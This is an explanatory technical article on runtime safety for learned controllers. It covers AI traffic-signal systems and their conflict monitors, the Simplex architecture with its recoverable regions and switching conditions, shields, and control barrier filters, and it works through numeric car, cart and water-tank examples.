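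In 9.16 hours, the system ran 32,389 one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan, though it failed to produce a usable decision in about 70 of them. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate of illegal recommendations is below one in about 10,800 decisions, or one every three hours. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the rule assumes independent decisions and traffic hardly changes from one second to the next. The run shows that the parts work together, but the case for safety at that intersection has to rest on the checks behind the policy.

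San Anselmo in California has had an AI-based controller at its busiest intersection since August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), cameras track cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, and the system simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second. It then selects the best timing from a set of allowable signal plans. The tracking is probably the learned part, while the choice of plan comes from a search over simulations. Restricting that search to allowable plans acts as a mask. The state also requires a conflict monitor as the last layer, whichever controller the town buys.

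The department estimates that the system reduced time spent in traffic by about 30%. This figure is tentative because it comes from one intersection and, according to the magazine Governing, the town had yet to work out the statistics and was relying on drivers' impressions. The town nevertheless plans to extend the system to all 12 of its signals. Installing it at the first intersection cost about $30,000, including $25,000 for cameras.

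Language models have also begun to control signals. *Traffic-R1* (2025) presents one with three billion parameters, small enough to run on a mobile-class chip, and reports that it manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day. A monitor that reads lamp voltages works the same way whether the controller is a small network or a language model.

### What the phase rules cost a learned policy

Agencies might hesitate to keep strict phase rules if the rules cancelled the benefit of learning. The best evidence on this comes from simulation. *Sim2Signal* (Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much performance a learned signal policy loses when conditions differ from its training. It covers 18 methods for reducing the loss, 33 settings and 10 road networks with one to 16 signals each, drawn from five places in the United States, Germany and China.

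The team trained policies in one traffic simulator and used a second simulator in place of real traffic. Before introducing any mismatch, they adjusted the two until a policy's average travel times in them were within about 19 seconds of each other. They then changed one thing at a time: what the policy observes, how the signal carries out its actions, how vehicles move, or what counts as success. The simulations contain no pedestrians.

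For the US phase rules, the team used four networks in Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona, which come with real signal plans. The policy had trained in a simulator where any phase could follow any other. The second simulator enforced minimum and maximum green times and, in three "barrier" variants, forbade about 43% of the transitions between phases. The strictest setting allowed each phase only one successor. When the policy requested a forbidden transition, the simulator ignored it and kept the current green.

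These restrictions caused some of the smallest losses in the benchmark. Retraining the policy under randomly drawn rules reduced the loss, as did two methods that adjust the training simulator to match the deployed one. Adding action shielding to each of the three reduced it further. The shield removes forbidden transitions from the policy's options, so the policy takes its highest-ranked legal choice. This improved traffic flow because the policy no longer lost turns to blocked requests, but it didn't improve compliance, since the simulator already blocked every illegal change.

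Delayed actions reduced the policy's performance most. The policy decided every 10 seconds, but its actions took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, as they might at a junction that shows drivers a countdown. Two to six decisions were therefore always waiting to take effect, each based on outdated traffic conditions. Two methods that predict the traffic when an action takes effect recovered most of the lost performance. Training under the same delay without such a prediction helped much less.

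The result should not discourage anyone from adding safety checks, because they add much less delay than the benchmark tested. Zhang and colleagues' software took under a millisecond, on average, to check and send a command, and the full chain of sensor repair and control in the 2026 street test took about 38 milliseconds. The yellow and all-red intervals take longer, about five seconds in the laboratory test, which is a quarter of the shortest delay in the benchmark.

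The results are simulated, each comes from a single random seed, and the phase rules were tested on only four networks. Each policy's score is also the average of its five best evaluations, which the team acknowledges is generous. Still, the finding makes sense, because most of the benefit of learned control comes from giving green time to the streets that need it, and the phase rules leave plenty of room for that.

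### Bad decisions and what would stop them

The table sets five bad decisions against the three layers. It assumes an American cabinet with the monitor limits described earlier.

| Bad decision | Mask in the policy | Timing rules in the controller | Signal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for two conflicting movements | Stops it | Stop it | Ends it within about half a second |
| Yellow too short for the road | Stops it if the policy cannot set yellows | Stop it if the stored yellow is right | Trips only below about 2.7 seconds |
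| Side street never gets a green | Stops it only with a limit on waiting | Stop it only if they force regular service | No effect |
| Crossing time too short for a slow walker | Stops it only down to the assumed walking speed | Same limit | No effect |
| Camera goes blind and the policy sees an empty road | No effect | Limit the harm if they force regular service | No effect |

Conflicting greens are the only entry that all three layers cover completely. They cover the yellow only partly. On a road where cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a driver with a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 129 metres to stop. During a three-second yellow, the car can cover 75 metres. A driver between 75 and 129 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. The road needs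 a yellow of about 5.2 seconds, but the monitor accepts three. Protection against that mistake depends on the controller, so a learned policy should have no authority to set yellows.

A fixed order of phases can keep a side street from waiting indefinitely. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), another simulation, the policy sets only the length of each of four greens, between 15 and 60 seconds. A driver who just misses a green waits at most for three other greens of 60 seconds and the yellows between them, or a little over three minutes. There is no such limit when the controller can choose any phase. In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, the outside software was the only source of requests for green, so a street that it ignored could presumably have waited forever. FuzzyLight's rule of serving the phase with the most waiting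 vehicles can also leave a quiet phase waiting, because two busy phases can keep having longer queues.

The slow walker is a different problem, because every layer may work as designed. American engineers usually time crossings for a walking speed of about 1.07 metres per second, which gives 19 seconds for a 20-metre crossing. Someone walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 25 seconds. When the time runs out, that person is still about five metres from the kerb, and the conflicting traffic gets a legal green. Only a longer crossing time or a sensor that detects the person would help.

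A failed camera can cause starvation too, because a dead detector often reports zero vehicles and the controller gives no green to a road that appears empty. In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues simulated this by cutting off the sensors on two of the four approaches to each intersection in a 12-intersection network in Jinan, China. Average travel time under one learned controller rose to 1,046 seconds, compared with 428 under fixed timings, which use no sensors. The researchers' repair method reduced it only to 867 seconds. In a network in Hangzhou, the same method cut travel time from 868 seconds to 395, below the 496 under fixed timings.

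Rafi and colleagues found sensor failure much less serious. It caused the smallest typical loss of the sensing faults in their benchmark, and even the best repair method often made things worse. The results probably differ because Rafi and colleagues made detectors fail lane by lane at random, whereas Li and colleagues blinded whole approaches. A policy can probably compensate for one missing lane using the lanes beside it, but it has no such data when a whole approach is missing. Fixed timings are a good fallback in that case if something detects the failure. The signal monitor cannot, because the lamps are behaving normally.

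### The risk of flashing operation

Flashing is safer than conflicting greens but more dangerous than a working signal. At a junction like the one in Michigan, drivers on the side road see flashing red and must pick a gap in traffic that doesn't have to stop. Misjudging the gap can cause a right-angle crash, one of the more harmful kinds because a car's side gives its occupants little protection.

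The crash evidence comes mainly from signals that flash on a schedule late at night. Polanis (2002) reported on 19 intersections in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where the city replaced late-night flashing with the normal signal cycle. Right-angle crashes during those hours fell by 78%. Some of that fall may be chance, because cities tend to change the signals with the worst recent records, and a very bad record usually improves by itself.

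The figure also does not carry over directly to a trip. Scheduled flashing happens when roads are quiet, and regular drivers expect it. A trip can come without warning at rush hour, when gaps are scarce but traffic is slower. A dark signal is probably worse at night, because a driver may not notice the junction. Many US states require drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but that rule helps only if drivers see the signal.

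As a rough guide, if right-angle crashes are four and a half times as frequent during flashing, a signal that flashes for one hour in every thousand would have about 0.35% more of them than one that never flashes. That is a small increase in exchange for protection against conflicting greens. If the signal flashed for one hour in ten, the increase would be 35%.

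## How does a Simplex architecture decide when to take control away?

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted high-performance controller with a verified fallback controller, and its monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. A monitor on a moving car has to act before a collision, whereas a traffic signal monitor can wait until conflicting greens appear because cutting the power ends them. The hard part is working out how long the Simplex monitor can safely leave the untrusted controller in charge.

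### Upgrading a plant while it runs

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved yield on a pilot plant with a fairly small change to a factory's control logic. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the existing code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

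The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and take the majority output. But identical copies share the same bugs, and voting also hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, even if the change is an improvement. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output becomes the majority. Sha and colleagues instead let the controllers differ, as long as each met the same requirements. For example, an oxygen mask can stand in for a pressurised cabin because both deliver enough oxygen. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the approach on plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in chip-making.

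Lui Sha made the general argument in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and Foo sets out its reliability model in seminar slides of the same name. The probability that a program runs for time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent developing it and k is a constant. If a team puts all its effort into one program, and that program has a 90% chance of completing a mission without failing, then splitting the effort equally among three versions gives each a chance of 0.9³, or about 73%. A majority vote among the three succeeds about 82% of the time even if their failures are independent, which is worse than the single program. A fallback a tenth as complex, built with a third of the effort, would complete the mission about 97% of the time. The exponential formula is an assumption, but the case for a simple fallback requires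 only that simple programs are much easier to get right.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in states where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

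### Why a list of forbidden commands is not enough

Some programs produce outputs that are easy to check. Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that cannot be verified, running beside a slow, verified one. A third program, small and also verified, lets the fast program rearrange the list but not alter the items, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead.

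A fixed list of forbidden outputs can rule out a pair of conflicting green lights, but it rarely works for control commands. "Accelerate", for example, is sensible 200 metres from a wall and disastrous at 30 metres. Sha proposed judging a command by the state it leads to. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest.

A monitor that checks only whether the current state is safe can intervene too late. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car is safe now because it isn't touching the wall, but in one second it will hit it. Looking one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. A car 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second will still be about a metre short of it after 0.2 seconds. A monitor that checks only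 whether the next state is safe wouldn't intervene, although the crash is already unavoidable.

### The recoverable region

The monitor needs to know which states the fallback can recover from. Let x be the state of the system, such as a car's distance from an obstacle and its speed. Let S be the set of states that break no safety limit. The recoverable region R is then

R = {x : starting from x, the fallback keeps the state in S for ever, whatever disturbances occur within the assumed bounds}.

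A car that can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. If the car is d metres from a wall, S contains every state with d ≥ 0, but R contains only those with d ≥ v²/(2b).

The safety proof works because the region R is invariant, meaning that if the fallback takes over inside R, the state stays there. This holds because every later point on a safe path also has a safe path ahead of it. In the version of Simplex that Foo summarises, the state must also converge to the set point, so the fallback must eventually return the plant to normal operation as well as keep it within limits.

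For most machines, nobody can compute R exactly, so engineers look for a smaller invariant region inside it. An underestimate is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene sooner than necessary. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* therefore gives the monitor two goals, keeping the system out of unsafe states and using the untrusted controller as much as possible.

### Finding the region with a Lyapunov function

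A Lyapunov function V is like a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and decreases whenever the fallback is in control. If V starts at or below a level c, it therefore stays at or below c under the fallback. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant region, and if they all lie inside S, the fallback can recover from any of them.

Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, write out the recipe for linear systems. Measure x from the set point. Under the fallback, x changes at the rate Ax, where the matrix A combines the physics of the machine with the fallback's response to it. Choose a positive definite matrix Q, meaning that xᵀQx is positive for every x other than zero, and solve

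AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. If P is positive definite too, V(x) = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is −xᵀQx. The region V ≤ c is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more.

Take a cart that must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its track. Let p be its position in metres and v its velocity in metres per second, and suppose the fallback gives it an acceleration of −p − v, which pulls it towards the centre and damps its motion. With Q as the identity matrix, the equation gives

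V = 1.5p² + pv + v².

The largest such ellipse that fits between p = −1 and p = 1 has c = 1.25. Whether a cart at p = 0.9 is inside it depends on the cart's velocity. If the cart is standing still, V is 1.215 and it is just inside. If it is moving back towards the centre at 0.5 metres per second, V is 1.015 and it is further inside. If it is moving outwards at the same speed, V is 1.915 and it is outside.

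The third cart also shows that the method is conservative. The fallback could have saved it, because the cart would have stopped at 0.998 metres and then returned. The ellipse excludes it because the true recoverable region isn't an ellipse. Engineers can exclude fewer recoverable states by using an optimiser to find the P that gives the largest ellipsoid within the limits. Foo notes that for chemical processes without a precise model, they may have to map the region by experiment.

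Only the fallback controller needs this analysis, which is a major advantage when the main controller is learned. Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise an earlier method for also needing a Lyapunov function for the main controller, because such a function is hard to find for learning-enabled systems.

### Finding the region with reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, which states a system can reach. Starting from a set of states, a program finds a larger set that contains every state the system could occupy a moment later, then repeats the calculation from that set. To map the recoverable region, engineers run this analysis on the system under the fallback controller, beginning from many small starting sets. They keep a starting set if its path avoids every unsafe state and ends in a region they have already proved invariant.

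This method can trace regions of almost any shape, so it leaves out less of the safe region than an ellipsoid does. The computation it needs rises steeply with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for distance and speed, but a trillion for a machine with six variables. Methods that need less computation enclose whole sets of states in simple shapes, but their errors accumulate. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has twice the area. The next step starts from the larger square, although half of its states could never occur. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It errs on the safe side, but after enough steps the computed set may include an unsafe state that the real system would never reach.

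*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. It proves a small core region safe with a relative of the Lyapunov method, then uses reachability analysis to add states from which the fallback is certain to reach the core. Most of the computation is done at design time. While the path-following robot is moving, the monitor only assembles the region that applies to the current conditions, such as how sharply the path bends. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period.

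Maderbacher and colleagues (2023) also start from a region verified in advance, but they run further reachability queries during operation, which can show that a seemingly necessary takeover isn't needed. This extra computation happens only near the edge of that region, where a better answer is useful.

### The switching condition

If a takeover takes any time, starting it at the edge of R is too late. Shen and Wang describe a fallback that takes control immediately when the state reaches the border of its region, as an ideal monitor would allow. A real monitor checks the state at intervals, and the brakes or motors need time to respond after it signals a takeover.

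Let τ be the time from one check until a takeover ordered at the next check has taken full effect. If a monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and a takeover needs another 0.1 seconds, τ is 0.2 seconds. Let Reach(x, τ) be every state that the system can pass through in that time, starting from x, under any command the actuators can carry out and any disturbance within bounds. The monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if

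Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R.

In words, whatever the untrusted controller does before the monitor can next stop it, the fallback must still be able to recover.

The safety proof is by induction on the checks. The system starts with the fallback in charge and the state inside R. If the state is in R at one check and the condition holds, the untrusted controller may act, and every state until the next possible takeover lies in R. If the condition fails at the next check, the monitor orders a takeover, and the previous check guarantees that the state will still be in R when the takeover takes effect. From then on, the fallback keeps it there. The state therefore never leaves R, which contains only safe states.

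As with the signal monitor, the cause of a bad command does not matter, because the proof depends on nothing about the untrusted controller except the physical limits of its actuators.

A monitor that allows for every possible command sometimes takes control away earlier than the actual command requires. A monitor placed between the controller and the actuators can see the command and hold it fixed until the next check, so it needs to consider only where that command leads. It can then let gentle commands through closer to the edge of the safe region.

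### A car approaching a wall

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and τ is 0.2 seconds. During those 0.2 seconds, the untrusted controller may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Full acceleration is the worst command it can give, because it leaves the car closer to the wall and moving faster.

With no delay, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. With the delay, the calculation has three steps.

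1. During the 0.2 seconds, the car covers 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 3 × 0.2² = 4.06 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.2 = 20.6 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes 20.6² / (2 × 5) = 42.44 metres.

The total is 46.5 metres. If the distance at a check is any shorter, the monitor must order the takeover. The extra 6.5 metres include 4.1 covered before braking and 2.4 due to the speed gained.

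For a general speed v, braking rate b and acceleration a, the required distance is

D = v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vτ + ½aτ²).

With these values, 1 + a/b is 1.6, so each metre the car travels during the delay adds 1.6 metres to the distance it needs.

| Speed | No delay | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 11.6 m | 13.3 m | 18.6 m | 28.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 43.2 m | 46.5 m | 56.6 m | 74.4 m |
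| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 94.8 m | 99.7 m | 114.6 m | 140.4 m |

At high speed, braking accounts for most of the stopping distance, so a faster monitor helps only a little. At 10 metres per second, a one-second delay nearly triples the distance. The formula also gives the maximum speed for a given detection range. If the car's sensors can detect an obstacle only 40 metres ahead, a monitor with a 0.2-second delay must keep the car below about 18.4 metres per second, although with no delay it could stop from 20.

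If the monitor can read each command and hold it back, it can use a less strict limit. A car coasting at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, so the monitor can let it coast until it is 44 metres from the point where it must stop.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine. If the road is wet and the brakes manage 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, a monitor that acts exactly at 46.5 metres will let the car hit the wall at about 13 metres per second (47 km/h), even though its calculation was valid. An engineer who expects wet roads has to use 3 in the calculation, or measure the grip, and accept earlier takeovers. Damage can also invalidate the model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so the original Simplex design may no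 longer work.

Disturbances need bounds for the same reason. A slope that reduces braking by half a metre per second squared is easy to allow for if someone thinks of it, but the proof does not cover a gust or a gradient beyond the assumed range.

The monitor also depends on measurements of the system's state. If a range sensor may read up to 2 metres too long, the threshold must be 2 metres higher. A known maximum error only requires a larger distance margin. A faulty sensor with no known maximum error can defeat the whole scheme, as Crenshaw concedes for an early Simplex prototype that kept a pendulum balanced. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, adds that an attacker's false readings have no error rate that an engineer could use to calculate a suitable margin.

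τ must be the longest possible delay, not the average one. If a busy processor increases the delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds just when the untrusted controller is accelerating, the car in the example hits the wall at about 10 metres per second. Sha lists timeliness and protection among the properties that engineers must verify. Protection means that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the fallback or the switching software, which is one reason to run these on separate hardware from the complex software.

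The proof also assumes that the limits don't change. If a lorry pulls out ahead of the car, the safe set S shrinks at once, and a state that was recoverable may no longer be. Shen and Wang studied this case for linear systems. Redesigning the fallback controller takes too long, so they keep it and change the target state it steers towards, which moves and resizes the ellipsoid. Their program searches for an allowed target whose ellipsoid contains the current state but none of the newly forbidden ones.

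In simulations, this was about 100 to 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, it restored the guarantee in 49% of cases, while redesign did so in none. No choice of target can help if the new limits already exclude the current state. In the car example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will hit a lorry that pulls out 30 metres ahead unless the car can steer around it.

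### Handing control back

A fallback that kept control after every takeover would be safe but would leave the better controller unused. If the monitor uses the same threshold for taking over and handing back, however, control can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. This happens when the untrusted controller keeps pushing the state outwards and the fallback keeps pulling it back in. The monitor switches to the fallback when the state crosses the threshold, switches back as soon as the state returns, and must then switch again. With a check every 0.02 seconds, control could switch dozens of times a second.

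Chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, does not break the safety proof, because the monitor returns control to the learned controller only when the switching condition holds. But it wears out valves, brakes and gearboxes, and passengers would not tolerate it for long. It can also keep the system from settling. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if designers don't handle the switching properly. This can happen even when each controller is stable by itself, since each may undo the other's progress.

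The usual remedy is to hand control back to the complex controller only when the state is well inside the region. According to Crenshaw, the early pendulum prototype had two nested envelopes. The pendulum had to stay inside the outer one at all times, and the complex controller could run only while the pendulum was inside the inner one.

In the cart example, the gap between the two thresholds limits how often control can change hands. Suppose the motor can accelerate the cart by at most 1.25 metres per second squared in either direction, and τ is 0.05 seconds. V can then rise by less than 0.25 before a takeover takes effect, so the monitor can safely let the untrusted controller run until V reaches 1. If the monitor hands control back at V = 0.5, the fallback must first halve V, which takes between about 0.5 and 1.3 seconds depending on where the cart is. Control can therefore change hands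 at most a few times a second, however badly the untrusted controller behaves. A lower threshold for handing back would make the changes rarer, but the fallback would stay in charge for longer.

A minimum time in each mode, called a dwell time, has a similar effect. Designers can also borrow a rule from the signal monitor and latch the fallback after several takeovers, because a controller that keeps reaching the limit probably has a persistent fault.

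Sometimes the fallback cannot hand control back. If the fallback's takeover takes effect exactly at the edge of R, the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. Full braking reduces both at the same rate, so the car never gains spare distance and has to stop.

Designers can avoid abrupt changes by blending the two controllers' commands and increasing the fallback's share as the danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues point out that such blends are hard to prove safe because the commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it.

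Foo reports a more optimistic view, that takeovers should seldom interfere because a fallback designed for stability usually has a larger envelope than a controller designed for performance. This is plausible for hand-designed controllers but less certain for learned ones, which may perform best close to the limits. Training also doesn't encourage a learned controller to stay in states from which the fallback could recover, unless the designers add an incentive to do so.

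### Checking the fallback's plan at runtime

The methods above need a fallback verified in advance, which tends to rule out the most capable candidates. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), meaning machines under computer control. In its Black-Box Simplex, the fallback may be an unverified neural network or planning program, because the monitor checks each of its plans while the system runs.

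At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the fallback proposes a sequence of commands to follow it. The monitor uses its model of the machine to predict where these commands would take it. If the whole path is safe and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still, the monitor carries out the controller's command and stores the fallback sequence. If the path fails the check, the monitor discards both proposals and carries out the next command in the previously stored sequence.

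Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres behind a stationary lorry, with steps of 0.2 seconds and negligible computing time. At each step, the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the fallback proposes to brake to a stop afterwards at 5 metres per second squared.

| Step | Distance to lorry | Speed | Distance the proposal needs | Monitor's decision |
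|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 46.5 m | Accelerate, store the braking plan |
| 2 | 55.9 m | 20.6 m/s | 49.1 m | Accelerate, store the new braking plan |
| 3 | 51.76 m | 21.2 m/s | 51.82 m | Reject, start the plan stored at step 2 |

The car stops about 7 metres short of the lorry. The margin is that large because the stored plan brakes immediately, without the 0.2 seconds of acceleration that the monitor rejected.

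The proof by induction is then short. The system starts with a stored plan that has passed the check. At every later step, it either stores a new plan that has passed or continues with the old one, so a checked plan is always available. The proof does not depend on the fallback's quality, because if the fallback proposes a plan that fails the check, the monitor rejects it and follows the stored plan.

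A more capable fallback lets the learned controller keep control for longer. At step 3, a planner that knew the next lane was empty could have proposed changing lanes and then braking, which a verified braking controller could never do. Moving 3 metres sideways at up to 4 metres per second squared takes about 1.7 seconds. The car would cover about 38 metres in that time and would have about 47 available, so the monitor could have approved the learned controller's acceleration.

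The method also simplifies handing back control. The untrusted controller makes a new proposal at every step and regains control as soon as a proposal passes together with a plan. Chattering is still possible, so designers may want to add a minimum delay before control returns.

Black-Box Simplex still depends on the plant model, the disturbance bounds and the state estimate, and each plan must end somewhere safe. A car can end a plan by stopping, but aircraft can't stop in midair, so their plans might end in holding circles that do not cross.

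The main drawback is computing time, because the monitor must check a whole path at every step instead of testing whether one point lies inside an ellipsoid. Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks may miss their deadlines on the small processors common in machines. A missed deadline need not be dangerous, since the monitor can follow the stored plan as if the check had failed. But if the processor is too slow to finish the checks on time, the car will keep braking even when the road is empty.

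## How can a filter correct an unsafe action without taking over?

A safety filter receives the learned controller's proposed action and passes on the closest action that keeps the system safe. A safe proposal goes through unchanged. The Simplex switch can only choose between two controllers, so a car whose learned controller commands slightly too much throttle may get full braking. A filter can instead reduce the throttle slightly and leave the controller's other commands unchanged.

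The right kind of filter depends mostly on the actions the controller can take. A shield suits a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, while a control barrier function suits continuous commands, such as acceleration. A predictive filter also handles continuous commands, but it searches for a safe plan at every step instead of relying on a safe region worked out in advance.

### Shields

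A shield enforces a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, such a rule can cover several moments in a sequence. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids a certain action from occurring in three consecutive states.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller learns to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Half of the wear rule reads

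G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where G means "at every step" and X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

A program builds the shield in advance from the rule and a rough model of the tank:

1. It combines them into a game. In each round, one player chooses how the water level changes, within the model's limits, and the other chooses a valve setting.
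2. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks every state from which the first player can force a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. It permits an action only if the action leads to a state that is still unmarked.

The unmarked states are a discrete version of the recoverable region. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the program finishes in under a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

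At runtime, the shield only has to look up the current state. It can come before the controller and provide a list of permitted actions, like the masks on traffic signal policies, or come after it and replace a forbidden action. In the second arrangement, the controller can rank several actions, and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the environment stays within the model, and that the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily, given what the model allows. But the construction treats any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller, and from then on the shield permits everything. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, the shield could stop protecting the tank just when protection was needed. An engineer would do better to treat such an observation as a fault and trip the system.

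### Control barrier functions

For continuous commands, the filter needs a measure of how much room is left. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that the filter enforces, which in its simplest form is

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but no faster than α times its current size per second. It therefore stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, where h₀ is the starting margin.

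At each step, the filter uses the state and the proposed command u₀ to find the command u that minimises (u − u₀)² while meeting the condition. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. The quadratic program requires the command's effect on the system to be proportional to the command's size, so that the condition is linear in u. With one command and one condition, a formula gives u directly.

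Take the car approaching a wall again, with distance d, speed v and maximum braking b, but this time ignore delay. A natural margin is the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/(2b). The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/b.

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, with b = 5, the margin h is 20 metres. Suppose the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the filter lets the car hold its speed. With α = 0.5, the limit is 5 × (0.5 − 1) = −2.5, so the car brakes at half its full rate.

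The distance d alone would not work as the margin, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues handle such cases with conditions on higher derivatives, which in simulation let a two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. They also show how to build h from a backup manoeuvre, as the smallest margin the manoeuvre would reach. If the manoeuvre is full braking, the smallest distance to the wall is d − v²/(2b), which is the h used above. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the filter doesn't then need more braking than the brakes can provide.

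### Tuning the filter

The constant α sets the balance between performance and caution. If it were zero, the limit would be −b at every distance, and the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. Some earlier barrier methods imposed a condition this strict. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed it inside the safe region, where the margin can safely shrink. If α is very large, the filter does nothing until the car is almost at the edge of that region and then requires full braking, much as a switch would.

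At 20 metres per second, a filter with α = 0.5 starts to reduce the requested acceleration of 3 metres per second squared at 104 metres from the wall. With α = 1 it starts at 72 metres, and with α = 2 it starts at 56 metres.

Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the wall with α = 1, and the learned controller keeps commanding acceleration. The filter allows no acceleration at first, then brakes at about 3 metres per second squared after one second and about 4.1 after two. After a little over five seconds, the car is moving very slowly about 10 centimetres from the wall. An ideal switch would let the car accelerate for 0.6 seconds and then brake fully, a sudden change in acceleration of 8 metres per second squared that passengers would feel.

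A small α lets the margin shrink only slowly, which gives sensors and people more time to notice a problem, but it can't make up for a wrong model. On the wet road from the Simplex example, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, yet with 60 metres left, a filter that assumes b = 5 still calculates 20 metres to spare.

Designers can allow for errors of known size. Suppose a slope may change the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 metres per second squared either way. The guaranteed braking then falls to 4.5 metres per second squared, which reduces h to 15.6 metres, and the filter must also subtract 0.5 from its acceleration limit. With α = 1, the car now has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, whereas before it could hold its speed.

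The filter's update interval also limits α. If the filter recalculates every 0.2 seconds, α should not exceed about 5, because a larger value could let the car use more than its whole margin before the next calculation.

Barrier filters already protect equipment from code that nobody has verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit a program over the internet to drive small robots as a group. Checking every program by hand would take far too long, so a barrier filter prevents collisions and otherwise changes the users' commands as little as possible. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies the same idea to a controller that smooths traffic but isn't necessarily safe by itself.

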